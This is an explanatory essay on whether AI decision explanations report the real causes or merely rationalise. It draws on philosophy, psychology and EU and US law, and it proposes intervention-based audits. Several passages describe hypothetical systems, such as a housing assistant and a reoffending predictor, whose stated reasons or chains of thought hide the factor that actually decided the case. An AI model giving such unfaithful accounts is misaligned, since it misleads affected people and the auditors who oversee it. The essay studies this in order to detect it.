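# Explanations given after an AI decision and explanations that shape it

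## Explaining a decision and causing it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to decide job applications, prison terms and medical diagnoses. Many of them learned from data how to turn a case into an answer, and as Peters notes in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), they may do so through millions of interacting parameters that even experts struggle to follow. People affected by the decisions still want to know the reasons for them, so developers equip such systems to list the factors that counted or give a few sentences of reasons. Such an explanation may describe, accurately or not, a decision that another process made, or it may be part of the process itself, so that different reasons would have led to a different decision.

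In an invented example, a city council uses an AI assistant to rank applicants for emergency housing. Each application gives the date the applicant must leave their home, their number of dependants, and their postcode. The assistant returns a ranking and a short note on each applicant. According to the notes, it weighed urgency and dependants. One applicant, a mother of one, ranks too low to get one of the rooms free that week, and her note gives low urgency as the reason.

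If the note is right, the assistant compared her leaving date, five weeks away, with the other dates, gave her a low urgency rating and ranked her by it. In that case, she would have got a room if she had been leaving the next day.

Now suppose the assistant learned from years of decisions in which officials seldom housed people from her postcode, and it repeats that pattern. Her postcode put her below the cutoff. A separate text-writing component then took the refusal as given and cited her leaving date as a respectable reason for it. If her leaving date had been tomorrow, she still wouldn't have got a room, and the note might have mentioned that she has only one child. The note is the same in both versions, so she can't tell from its wording which one she is in.

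A post-hoc explanation comes from a process other than the one that made the decision, usually afterwards, and may or may not be accurate. A rationalisation makes a decision look reasonable but does not report what produced it. The note in the postcode version is a rationalisation, and it could have come about without anyone at the council meaning to deceive. A constraining explanation states factors that help determine the decision, so changing them can change the outcome. If the assistant has to commit to an urgency rating and then rank from that rating, its explanation constrains the ranking.

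Faithfulness, the last of the four, is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that produced the decision. It is a matter of degree because decisions usually have several causes. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) calls a person's causal understanding of a model's output partial if they have correctly identified at least one cause, and full if they have identified every cause and misidentified none. If the leaving date and the postcode both counted against the applicant, a note that mentions only the date is true but omits the postcode, which an auditor would most want to know about. Baron also warns that people can find an explanation satisfying because it is familiar or suggests a clear plan of action, even if they learn nothing about causes from it. The applicant's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that her note is faithful.

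### Before and after

Whether an AI system's reasons affected its answer is a separate question from when it produced them. The term "post hoc", Latin for "after this", encourages people to classify explanations by timing and to trust reasons given before an answer more than reasons given after it.

An explanation given after a decision can be accurate. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a bad driver who explains that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal. He is right, even though he leaves out nearly all the physics and chemistry. The omissions would matter only if they led him to the wrong remedy. Similarly, a program could rerun the council's ranking with different leaving dates, find that an earlier date would have secured the applicant a room, and report this a week after the refusal. (LIME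 and SHAP, two widely used explanation tools, also work by altering the inputs to a finished model.) The report would be faithful but not constraining, because the ranking was over before the report was written.

In the opposite case, reasons come before a decision but have no effect on it. This is easiest to see in a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. To write, it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.

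If the housing assistant is a language model, it reads the form, writes a paragraph about leaving dates and dependants, and then writes its verdict. It computes each new word from all the text so far, so the paragraph can influence the verdict. But that text also includes the form, so the postcode can influence the verdict directly. The postcode may also tilt the model towards refusal before the reasoning begins. The model then writes a paragraph that leads to refusal, and gives the same verdict it would have given without the paragraph. Interview panels sometimes do much the same when they settle on a candidate as soon as they meet, then fill in the scoring sheet before they vote.

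### Paths from the form to the verdict

The input, here the form, affects which reasons the text states. Those reasons may in turn affect the decision, and the input may also affect the decision directly, without passing through the stated reasons. If an explanation constrains the decision completely, there is no direct path, and the postcode can affect the decision only through the stated urgency and dependants. If the explanation is idle, all of the input's influence takes the direct path. A real system can have both paths at once, and researchers have ways of estimating how much influence takes each.

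To find out which path is at work, somebody has to intervene. An intervention changes one factor while holding the others fixed, to see whether the decision changes. In the housing case the two versions come apart as soon as an auditor does this to the form:

| Change to the form | Result if urgency decided | Result if postcode decided |
|---|---|---|
| None | No room | No room |
| Leaving date becomes tomorrow | Room | No room |
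| Postcode becomes that of a favoured district | No room | Room |

Editing the form shows which facts about the applicant affect the verdict, but not whether the stated reasons do. The leaving date could affect the verdict directly, while the sentence about urgency is correct but has no effect. To test the reasons, the auditor must leave the form alone, edit the chain of thought, for example by replacing "low urgency" with "high urgency", and let the model continue from there. If the verdict changes, the text has some influence on it. This second test is no use for a note written after the decision, because editing the note can't change a decision already made. The auditor can only check whether the factor named in the note made a difference. It is also hard to change one fact on the form while holding everything else fixed. If the postcode is new but the form still names the old neighbourhood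 school, the model can still infer where the family lives.

Without an intervention, an auditor might read a thousand old notes and find "low urgency" on almost every refusal and on none of the offers. This pattern would appear if urgency ratings caused the refusals, but it would also appear if the text-writing component produced the phrase every time it received a refusal. In the second case, the match could be perfect even though the reasons had no influence on the decisions. The postcode could also lower the urgency rating and the ranking separately, making the two correlated even though neither affects the other.

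Psychologists face this problem when they study human moral judgement. Turiel and colleagues found in 1991 that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while those who thought it begins later generally did not. They interpreted this as the belief shaping the judgement. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) objected that the correlation could equally arise if a gut feeling against abortion came first and produced the belief that supports it.

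An experiment can give better evidence of causation than a correlation can. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments. In the first, 165 people judged 48 moral dilemmas. About half were told to think of reasons that would justify each answer before giving it, and the rest were told to go with their gut reaction. Across the three experiments, thinking about reasons made people's answers follow moral norms more closely, but had no reproducible effect on how far the answers tracked costs and benefits. Ng and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Stanley and others, in which people weighed reasons after deciding and rarely changed their decisions. So thinking about reasons before deciding can change a moral judgement, at least in people. One limitation is that the reasons group in the first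 experiment also expected to have to explain themselves later. The experiments also varied only whether participants thought about reasons, not which reasons they considered, so they don't show whether the reason a particular person gives for an answer is what led to it.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The housing case depends on a distinction that philosophers drew long before anyone needed it for software. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it, while a motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If the minister is corrupt and introduces the tax because her husband's company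 sells low-sugar drinks, the company's profit is her motivating reason but not a normative reason for the tax.

She has done what the good reason recommends, and she could truthfully give that reason at a press conference. The refused applicant's case may be similar. Her need may really be less urgent than the others', and a fair official might also have placed her below the line. Low urgency would then be true of her and a good normative reason for the ranking, but the postcode still produced the ranking. An auditor who checks only whether the stated reason is good will pass both versions of the assistant.

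The classic argument on this point comes from Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). Many philosophers of the time denied that reasons could be causes. They held that giving someone's reason means redescribing the action so that it fits a familiar pattern of rules, aims and conventions. One of their examples was a driver who raises his arm near a turning. He knows he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it, so we see the movement as signalling and feel that we understand it.

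Davidson accepted that reasons do this, but replied that it leaves something out. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. The driver had a reason to raise his arm, but he may have been waving to a friend, and the pattern would fit equally well. It therefore doesn't explain what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. Davidson argued that the best explanation is causal, meaning that the agent's reason caused the action. He analysed a reason as a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson's essay did the most to make this the dominant view in the philosophy of action.

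Davidson uses "rationalization" for an explanation that gives the agent's real reason, which is almost the opposite of what "rationalisation" means here. His theory concerns agents with beliefs and desires, and whether a ranking program has any is open to dispute, but an auditor can use his argument without settling that question. A note that explains the assistant's refusal by citing the council's housing rules is like an explanation of the driver's arm movement that cites the traffic rules. Each gives some justification for the action without establishing what caused it.

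### How well people report their own reasons

People also misreport their reasons, often in good faith, so human explanations are an imperfect standard for judging an AI's. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position when asked why, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by remembering how they made it, though they conceded that some shoppers may have wanted to avoid looking foolish. Haidt extended the idea to morality. Asked about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, most people immediately call it wrong,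 then search for reasons, and keep their verdict even when each reason fails. Haidt proposed that people usually use moral reasoning to defend a judgment they have already made, like a lawyer building a case, and only rarely to reach one. He offered this as a plausible model, not an established fact, and *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes doubts about whether people see the siblings' act as harmless. If they don't, the harms they cited may have been their actual reasons.

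Peters disputes some writers on AI who infer from studies like these that human decisions are as opaque as a machine's, and that a machine need only offer the sort of after-the-fact reasons people offer. Newer evidence weakens the premise. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices. Reported and real weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and had a financial incentive to get the weights right described them less accurately than the person did. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study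 never tested introspection about deciding, because the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process and not a part of it.

These results can be reconciled. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to report an influence accurately when it is noticeable and they would expect it to matter, such as the size of a kitchen when renting a home. An official who is swayed by an applicant's postcode but believes that postcodes play no part in housing decisions is probably more like the stocking shoppers.

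## Deciding whether actual reasons are needed or good reasons are enough

Anyone who audits or designs the housing assistant must first decide what its explanations are for. They can look for the system's actual reasons, meaning the factors that produced each ranking, or ask only whether good reasons support the ranking, whatever produced it. The choice affects how much work follows. Finding actual reasons takes access to the system and repeated tests, while an auditor can look for good reasons with the case file, the housing policy and a list of results.

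### Justification without explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that good reasons are enough. They hold that people can trust a system nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and somebody can give an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. Humans have to supply this justification, which consists of normative reasons. They think the justification matters most for sensitive decisions and scarce resources, which would include emergency housing.

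Babic and colleagues separate trust from understanding. People have relied on paracetamol for decades although nobody fully knows how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and regulators behind it. Understanding can also reduce trust. They imagine a simple, transparent program that manages a queue for donor organs and weighs all the right factors, except that it cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would trust the program less.

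They also compare an auditor to an appeals judge. In American federal courts, an appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but she doesn't investigate his motives. Several legal arguments can lead to the same ruling, and the trial judge may not know what swayed him.

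Babic and colleagues' main case concerns Tom, who wants to know why a program has put him low in the queue for a kidney. They would answer with moral considerations, such as how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he would live compared with other patients. They then suppose that the queue holds 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health, and 50 White patients in their fifties and in poor health. The White patients fill the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. It is hard to see what could justify that order, and people can object to it without looking inside the program. A lottery that happened to produce the same order might be defensible as a neutral procedure, though they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. They leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcomes or both.

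### What a fair pattern can hide

The racial split in Tom's queue is total, so it is visible from the results alone. A smaller effect may not be. Suppose 2,000 families apply to the council in a year, 400 of them from the refused mother's district, and one family in five gets a room. About 80 families from her district would be expected to get one. If the assistant uses postcodes only to settle close calls, and three families lose a room as a result, the total falls to 77. Chance alone commonly moves such a total by eight or so, so the yearly figures look fair and the council can defend them with good reasons, even though three families lost a room because of where they live.

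Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also point out that developers often can't test for bias against a protected group, such as one defined by sexual orientation, because the data doesn't record who belongs to it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports an opposing argument by Krishnan that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias. That is plausible for a consistent bias against a large group whose membership is recorded, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know whether her own refusal was discriminatory.

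Babic and colleagues themselves need facts about causes at several points. In another of their examples, doctors facing a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, then discover that they refuse Black patients four times as often as White patients. The rule survives if the White patients were sicker, but it may not if the doctors more often missed illness in Black patients. They also mention the view that race should never enter into Tom's placing, whatever the consequences, and nobody can tell from his place in the queue whether it did. They concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to their appeals judge. The red sports car example also supports the case for actual reasons. People would object to that program only because they could read its rules, and if it had been opaque, they might never have noticed a slightly worse result for a few drivers.

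Looking for actual reasons doesn't mean tracing every calculation, just as the driver with the dead engine could leave out the physics. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the example of his daughter, who hits her brother and explains that he took her favourite toy. A parent can judge that reason without being told how she moved her arm. An auditor needs the same level of detail, and can often get it by changing the postcode and checking whether the decision changes.

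A result can be correct even when the reason for it is bad. In Robbins's example, a program labels someone a dangerous criminal because of his race, and he happens to be dangerous. Robbins adds that being right by luck in one case is no guide to later ones. Similarly, a chess player who moves a piece to make the board look balanced may find the best move, but that is no reason to trust her advice about the next one.

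### Explanations that help doctors

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend explanations that only approximate how a system works, and judge them by their effect on the people who use them. In one study they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the parts of the image that influenced its prediction than with the black-box system alone. Experts who saw the highlighting were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

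Hatherley and colleagues claim that explanations have two other benefits. They can give doctors a functional understanding of a system, meaning the ability to predict how its output would change if the patient's data changed. Explanations can also help doctors justify their own decisions to patients, especially when combined with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and what the developers did to avoid bias.

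They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Explanation tools have produced reassuring explanations for untrained models, and people have trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones. In some experiments, explanations increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict a model's outputs. Buijsman lists the same experiment among several in which explanations did little or nothing to improve people's reliance on a system or their overall performance. Both accounts can be right, because someone may predict a system better without making better decisions with it.

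The benefits therefore depend on how a hospital uses the explanations. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before they see the system's answer. They also recommend combining several explanations, training staff thoroughly and monitoring the system after its introduction. A hospital can then measure whether its doctors find more lesions. It doesn't have to know whether the highlighting accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, since inaccurate highlighting may still direct a radiologist to the right part of the lung.

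The same explanation could mislead someone who relies on it for another purpose. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can't reliably reveal when a system depends on a spurious correlation. They also describe a manager who blames lack of money for rejecting an upgrade to the company's technology, when he really fears for his own role. Lack of money is a good reason to refuse, but finding the money wouldn't change his mind. Likewise, if the refused mother's postcode was the real obstacle, she could reapply with an earlier leaving date and still get no room.

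### Responsibility and disagreement

Baum and colleagues want the person who acts on a system's recommendation to be given the system's actual reasons. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects a Black woman called April on the advice of a hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but an accreditation body has approved it and Herbert has no reason to suspect it. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if they were in a position to know what they were doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is. An explanation could change this even if the system never uses race directly. If the explanation showed that April's college, hobbies and postcode counted heavily, Herbert might recognise the college as historically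 Black and check how the system rated similar candidates.

Actual reasons are needed most when the human and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out of its own top three. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons Herbert can't tell which, so choosing between its judgement and his own is arbitrary. He could ignore the system whenever they disagree, but then it would add nothing to his judgement. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record sometimes settles the matter. However, Herbert and the system may have equally good records, and it is hard to establish how often either really picked the best applicant.

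A list of good reasons for rejecting April wouldn't help Herbert, because someone could write one whether or not the system had made a mistake. He has to know which facts the system relied on and how it used them. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system might disregard her degree, treat the bribe as evidence of bad character, or both. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended her without the bribe, he still won't know which it did, and he may agree with one use of the fact but not the other. So an intervention can show that a factor mattered without showing how the system used it.

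Baum and colleagues hope to obtain such reasons by building a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that this can't work under either of the two main philosophical accounts of reason explanation. The first account treats reasons as causes or dispositions of the agent. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of the action, and it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to that attitude. The second account holds that a reason explanation shows what was good about a decision from the decision-maker's point of view. This requires the decision-maker to have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the explainer to be able to say why a given consideration mattered to it. Graff concludes that these tools give causal explanations at most, and that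 calling them reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on them too heavily.

Part of this dispute is about words. Baum and colleagues use "motivating reason" loosely, for information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and they don't claim that the system is aware of it. An auditor checking whether the postcode affected a decision needs only a causal finding, so Graff's argument doesn't prevent her from doing her job. The argument matters more to Herbert if he hopes to reason with the system as he would with a colleague. He may learn that April's college lowered her score, but the system may have no view about why it should. Taylor (2023) makes a wider point in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, that the moral motives for wanting explanations often call for information about reasons that automated systems may be unable to give.

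Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Buijsman describes a study of 181 recruiters in which those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. In another study, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually stuck to their first answer.

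His solution is to keep opaque systems away from the final decision. One system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can explain it from the test results. A health insurer automatically pays the claims that its system scores highly and sends the rest to employees who judge them without AI, so a person can explain every rejection. The insurer's method would suit the council less well, because automatically offering a scarce room to one family also means refusing it to another. The sepsis method would be easier to adapt, since the assistant could point out missing documents or contradictory dates and leave officials to rank the families.

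### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli and the other writers Peters disputes think it unfair to ask more of machines than of people. They argue that a system's explanations need only be as good a guide to its behaviour as human explanations are to human behaviour. Buijsman summarises a related argument by London about medicine. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could leave diseases undiagnosed.

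Peters answers that giving a reason changes how people behave afterwards. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires an equally inexperienced candidate, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has an incentive to make her stated reason true of her later decisions. Peters cites an experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, who tricked people into believing they had endorsed the opposite of their real view on a policy. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for the opposite view. Participants' attitudes shifted toward that view, and the shift was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

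A separate explanation tool does not make the model it describes keep to the stated reason. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while its explanation tool gives age as the reason, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. People who are used to humans keeping to the reasons they give may assume that the system will do the same, and trust it too much.

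His argument shows only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's. It also concerns future decisions, so it offers little to an applicant if an official refused her yesterday and made up the reason afterwards. A simpler reason to ask more of machines is that auditors can test them more thoroughly. They can run the housing assistant on the same form a hundred times with different postcodes, but an official would remember the form. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) takes a more favourable view of explanation tools in science, arguing that they can supply public justification for an opaque system's outputs.

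### Knowing which grounds are acceptable

Robbins doubts that demanding explanations from AI achieves much. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Refusing a loan calls for one, but flagging a mole for a biopsy doesn't, even when a doctor does it. Even when a decision does need explaining, as with the loan, he thinks a bank employee can use the explanation to check the refusal only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, such as the applicant's debts and income. If she knows that, Robbins argues, the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

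Babic and colleagues reply that people may know the right considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to judge applicants only by their college grades and an entrance test, then use machine learning to find the combination that best predicts talent. An auditor can also know that a ground is forbidden without knowing all the acceptable ones. The council may be unsure how to weigh a second child against an earlier leaving date, but certain that postcodes shouldn't count.

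The problem is more serious when nobody knows whether a reason for a decision is acceptable. If a diagnostic system relied on a particular eye colour, doctors couldn't tell from the explanation alone whether to accept the diagnosis. Robbins grants that the explanation could still give them a hypothesis to test.

### Matching the explanation to its purpose

An auditor can decide whether she needs the actual reasons by imagining two systems that made identical decisions for different reasons. She needs the actual reasons if her conclusions about the two systems would differ; otherwise, she can work from results and good reasons. She should repeat this test whenever someone wants to use an explanation for a new purpose. For example, a trial showing that highlighted X-rays make radiologists more accurate is no evidence that the highlighting would expose discrimination.

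| Purpose | Are actual reasons needed? | What to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a refusal | Yes, if the applicant disputes the reasoning; no, if she only wants to correct a fact or a person will decide her case afresh | The factors that decided her case, or the recorded data she wants to correct |
| Detecting a forbidden ground | Yes; outcome figures can raise suspicion about a large group but can't settle one person's case | Results from rerunning the case with the suspect factor changed |
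| Assigning responsibility | Yes, if a person acts on the system's recommendation; no, if that person decides independently | The factors and their roles, before the person decides |
| Judging overall results | No, unless the verdict depends on why a disparity arose | Outcomes and error rates by group, with a moral case for the distribution |
| Improving a clinician's accuracy | No | A trial comparing clinicians with and without the explanations |

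## What the law asks an explanation to report

The law may already entitle the refused mother to the council's actual reasons. European data protection law gives people that right for fully automated decisions, and American law has a similar rule for refusals of credit. The European Union's newer AI Act also grants a right to an explanation, but its wording leaves more room for one that is clear without giving the actual reasons.

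### A phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, known in court as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, so CK asked for it.

The company replied that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, because her actual profile had led to a refusal of credit worth €10 a month.

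That court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it reached the actual profile, including why this differed from the result it had sent her, and a rationalisation would not satisfy that duty, however clear it was.

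The explanation must also be intelligible. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and that a system's complexity doesn't excuse its operator from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court added that a national judge could accept an explanation of how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The council could meet that standard by telling the mother that an earlier leaving date would have got her a room. If her postcode also affected the decision, the council would have to tell her that too.

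This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In CK's case, one company produced the score and another refused the contract. The Court had already held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that such a score is itself the decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The mother therefore probably has the right if the housing officials simply approve the ranking, but she may not if they weigh it against other evidence and decide for themselves.

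The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow CK to check that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice repeated that the explanation must describe what was actually applied, but it neither adopted the expert's list nor set another test of accuracy. It also said that if a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. The Court held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

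### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. This right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that control access to essential services, which would probably cover emergency housing.

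The deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The system's role is a matter of fact, so a council would be answering falsely if it described the assistant as one source among several when officials had approved its ranking without reading it. The "main elements" are less definite, because an official could list the considerations that support a refusal and present them as the main elements.

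*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice required actual reasons in CK's case for the same purpose, so it may also require them under Article 86. But Article 86 has no phrase like "actually applied", and an intelligible account of the decision might satisfy its wording. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the GDPR largely governs fully automated refusals.

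Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk systems. It didn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article keeps the general starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86.

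The European Commission also concluded, when it presented the proposal to member states in December 2025, that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect while the classification rules are postponed. Its slides are in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). They aren't law, but the final regulation postponed the same sections.

Some people may have to wait until after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), also amended, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Read literally, this means the mother might not be able to use Article 86 until August 2030 if the council introduced its assistant in 2026 and left its design unchanged. She could still rely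 on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

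Under the official commentary on Regulation B, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one that may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. It needn't explain how or why the factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she had lived there too briefly. The applicant may therefore know the factor without knowing its role, like Herbert, the manager who learned that a bribe mattered but not how the system had used it.

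The commentary also allows lenders to choose principal reasons in more than one way. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender scores two factors and requires 42 points in total:

| | Job history | Existing debts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 20 |
| Average of those who just passed | 18 | 24 |
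| Average of all applicants | 15 | 34 |

She falls furthest behind on job history, by eight points, when compared with people who just passed, and on debts, by 14, when compared with all applicants. Both methods use her real scores, yet they put different reasons first. A real notice may give up to about four reasons, so the two lists would often overlap, but they could differ more for a model with hundreds of inputs.

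The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it rejected the defence that an algorithm is too complex or opaque for the lender to identify the reasons for a decision. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders who use them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. In the second, from 2023, it said that lenders can't tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if the real reason is different or more specific. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of what she buys, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

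In May 2025 the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including the 2022 circular stating that opacity is no defence. Lenders still can't use opacity as a defence. Their duty doesn't depend on the status of either circular, because both only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require specific and accurate principal reasons.

### The end of the effects test

The bureau changed Regulation B itself in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The most relevant one removed the "effects test" (disparate impact), under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026.

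Suppose a lender's model marks down certain postcodes and, as a result, refuses Black applicants twice as often as White ones. Under the effects test, those refusal rates could support a claim whatever the lender's motives. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*, the new rule keeps the ban on disparate treatment, but a claim under that ban must show that the lender treated people differently on a prohibited ground such as race. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

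Proof now depends more on the lender's actual grounds, which are hard to find in a trained model. A biased loan officer may leave a revealing email, but a model that learned from old decisions to mark down certain postcodes may leave no comparable evidence. An auditor could change the postcode and show that it lowered the score, without showing that anyone chose postcodes because of race. Even if the lender's notice truthfully gave the postcode as a reason, the applicant would still lack proof of intent.

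Outcome figures still have some legal force. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate impact can still support claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws. The rule change therefore matters most for products such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) adds that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

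### Whether a system can supply what people want

Taylor doubts that automated systems can give the reasons people want. Her reason, in a passage quoted on the website downes.ca, is that asking for the reasons behind a decision means treating its source as a rational being like oneself. An automated system isn't one, so she thinks asking it to justify itself is as misguided as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. The site's own comment is that humans don't work that way either. The stocking study encouraged that suspicion, and later experiments partly answered it.

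Taylor recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead, to pursue the benefits people expected from explainability. The council would then examine how its rankings affect applicants, without asking the assistant why it ranked them that way. But in American consumer credit, the bureau has just removed the federal rule that let people base a claim on outcomes alone. A borrower there who follows Taylor's advice may have good evidence of unfairness but no claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

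Her argument also weakens the legal duties less than the hopes behind them. Dun & Bradstreet can find out which data lowered CK's score and what change would have raised it. If CK then asks why anyone should count her age or address against her, the company's staff must answer. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unworkable or badly targeted. The credit rules are at least narrower than a general right, since they apply to one kind of decision and mainly require the factors behind it.

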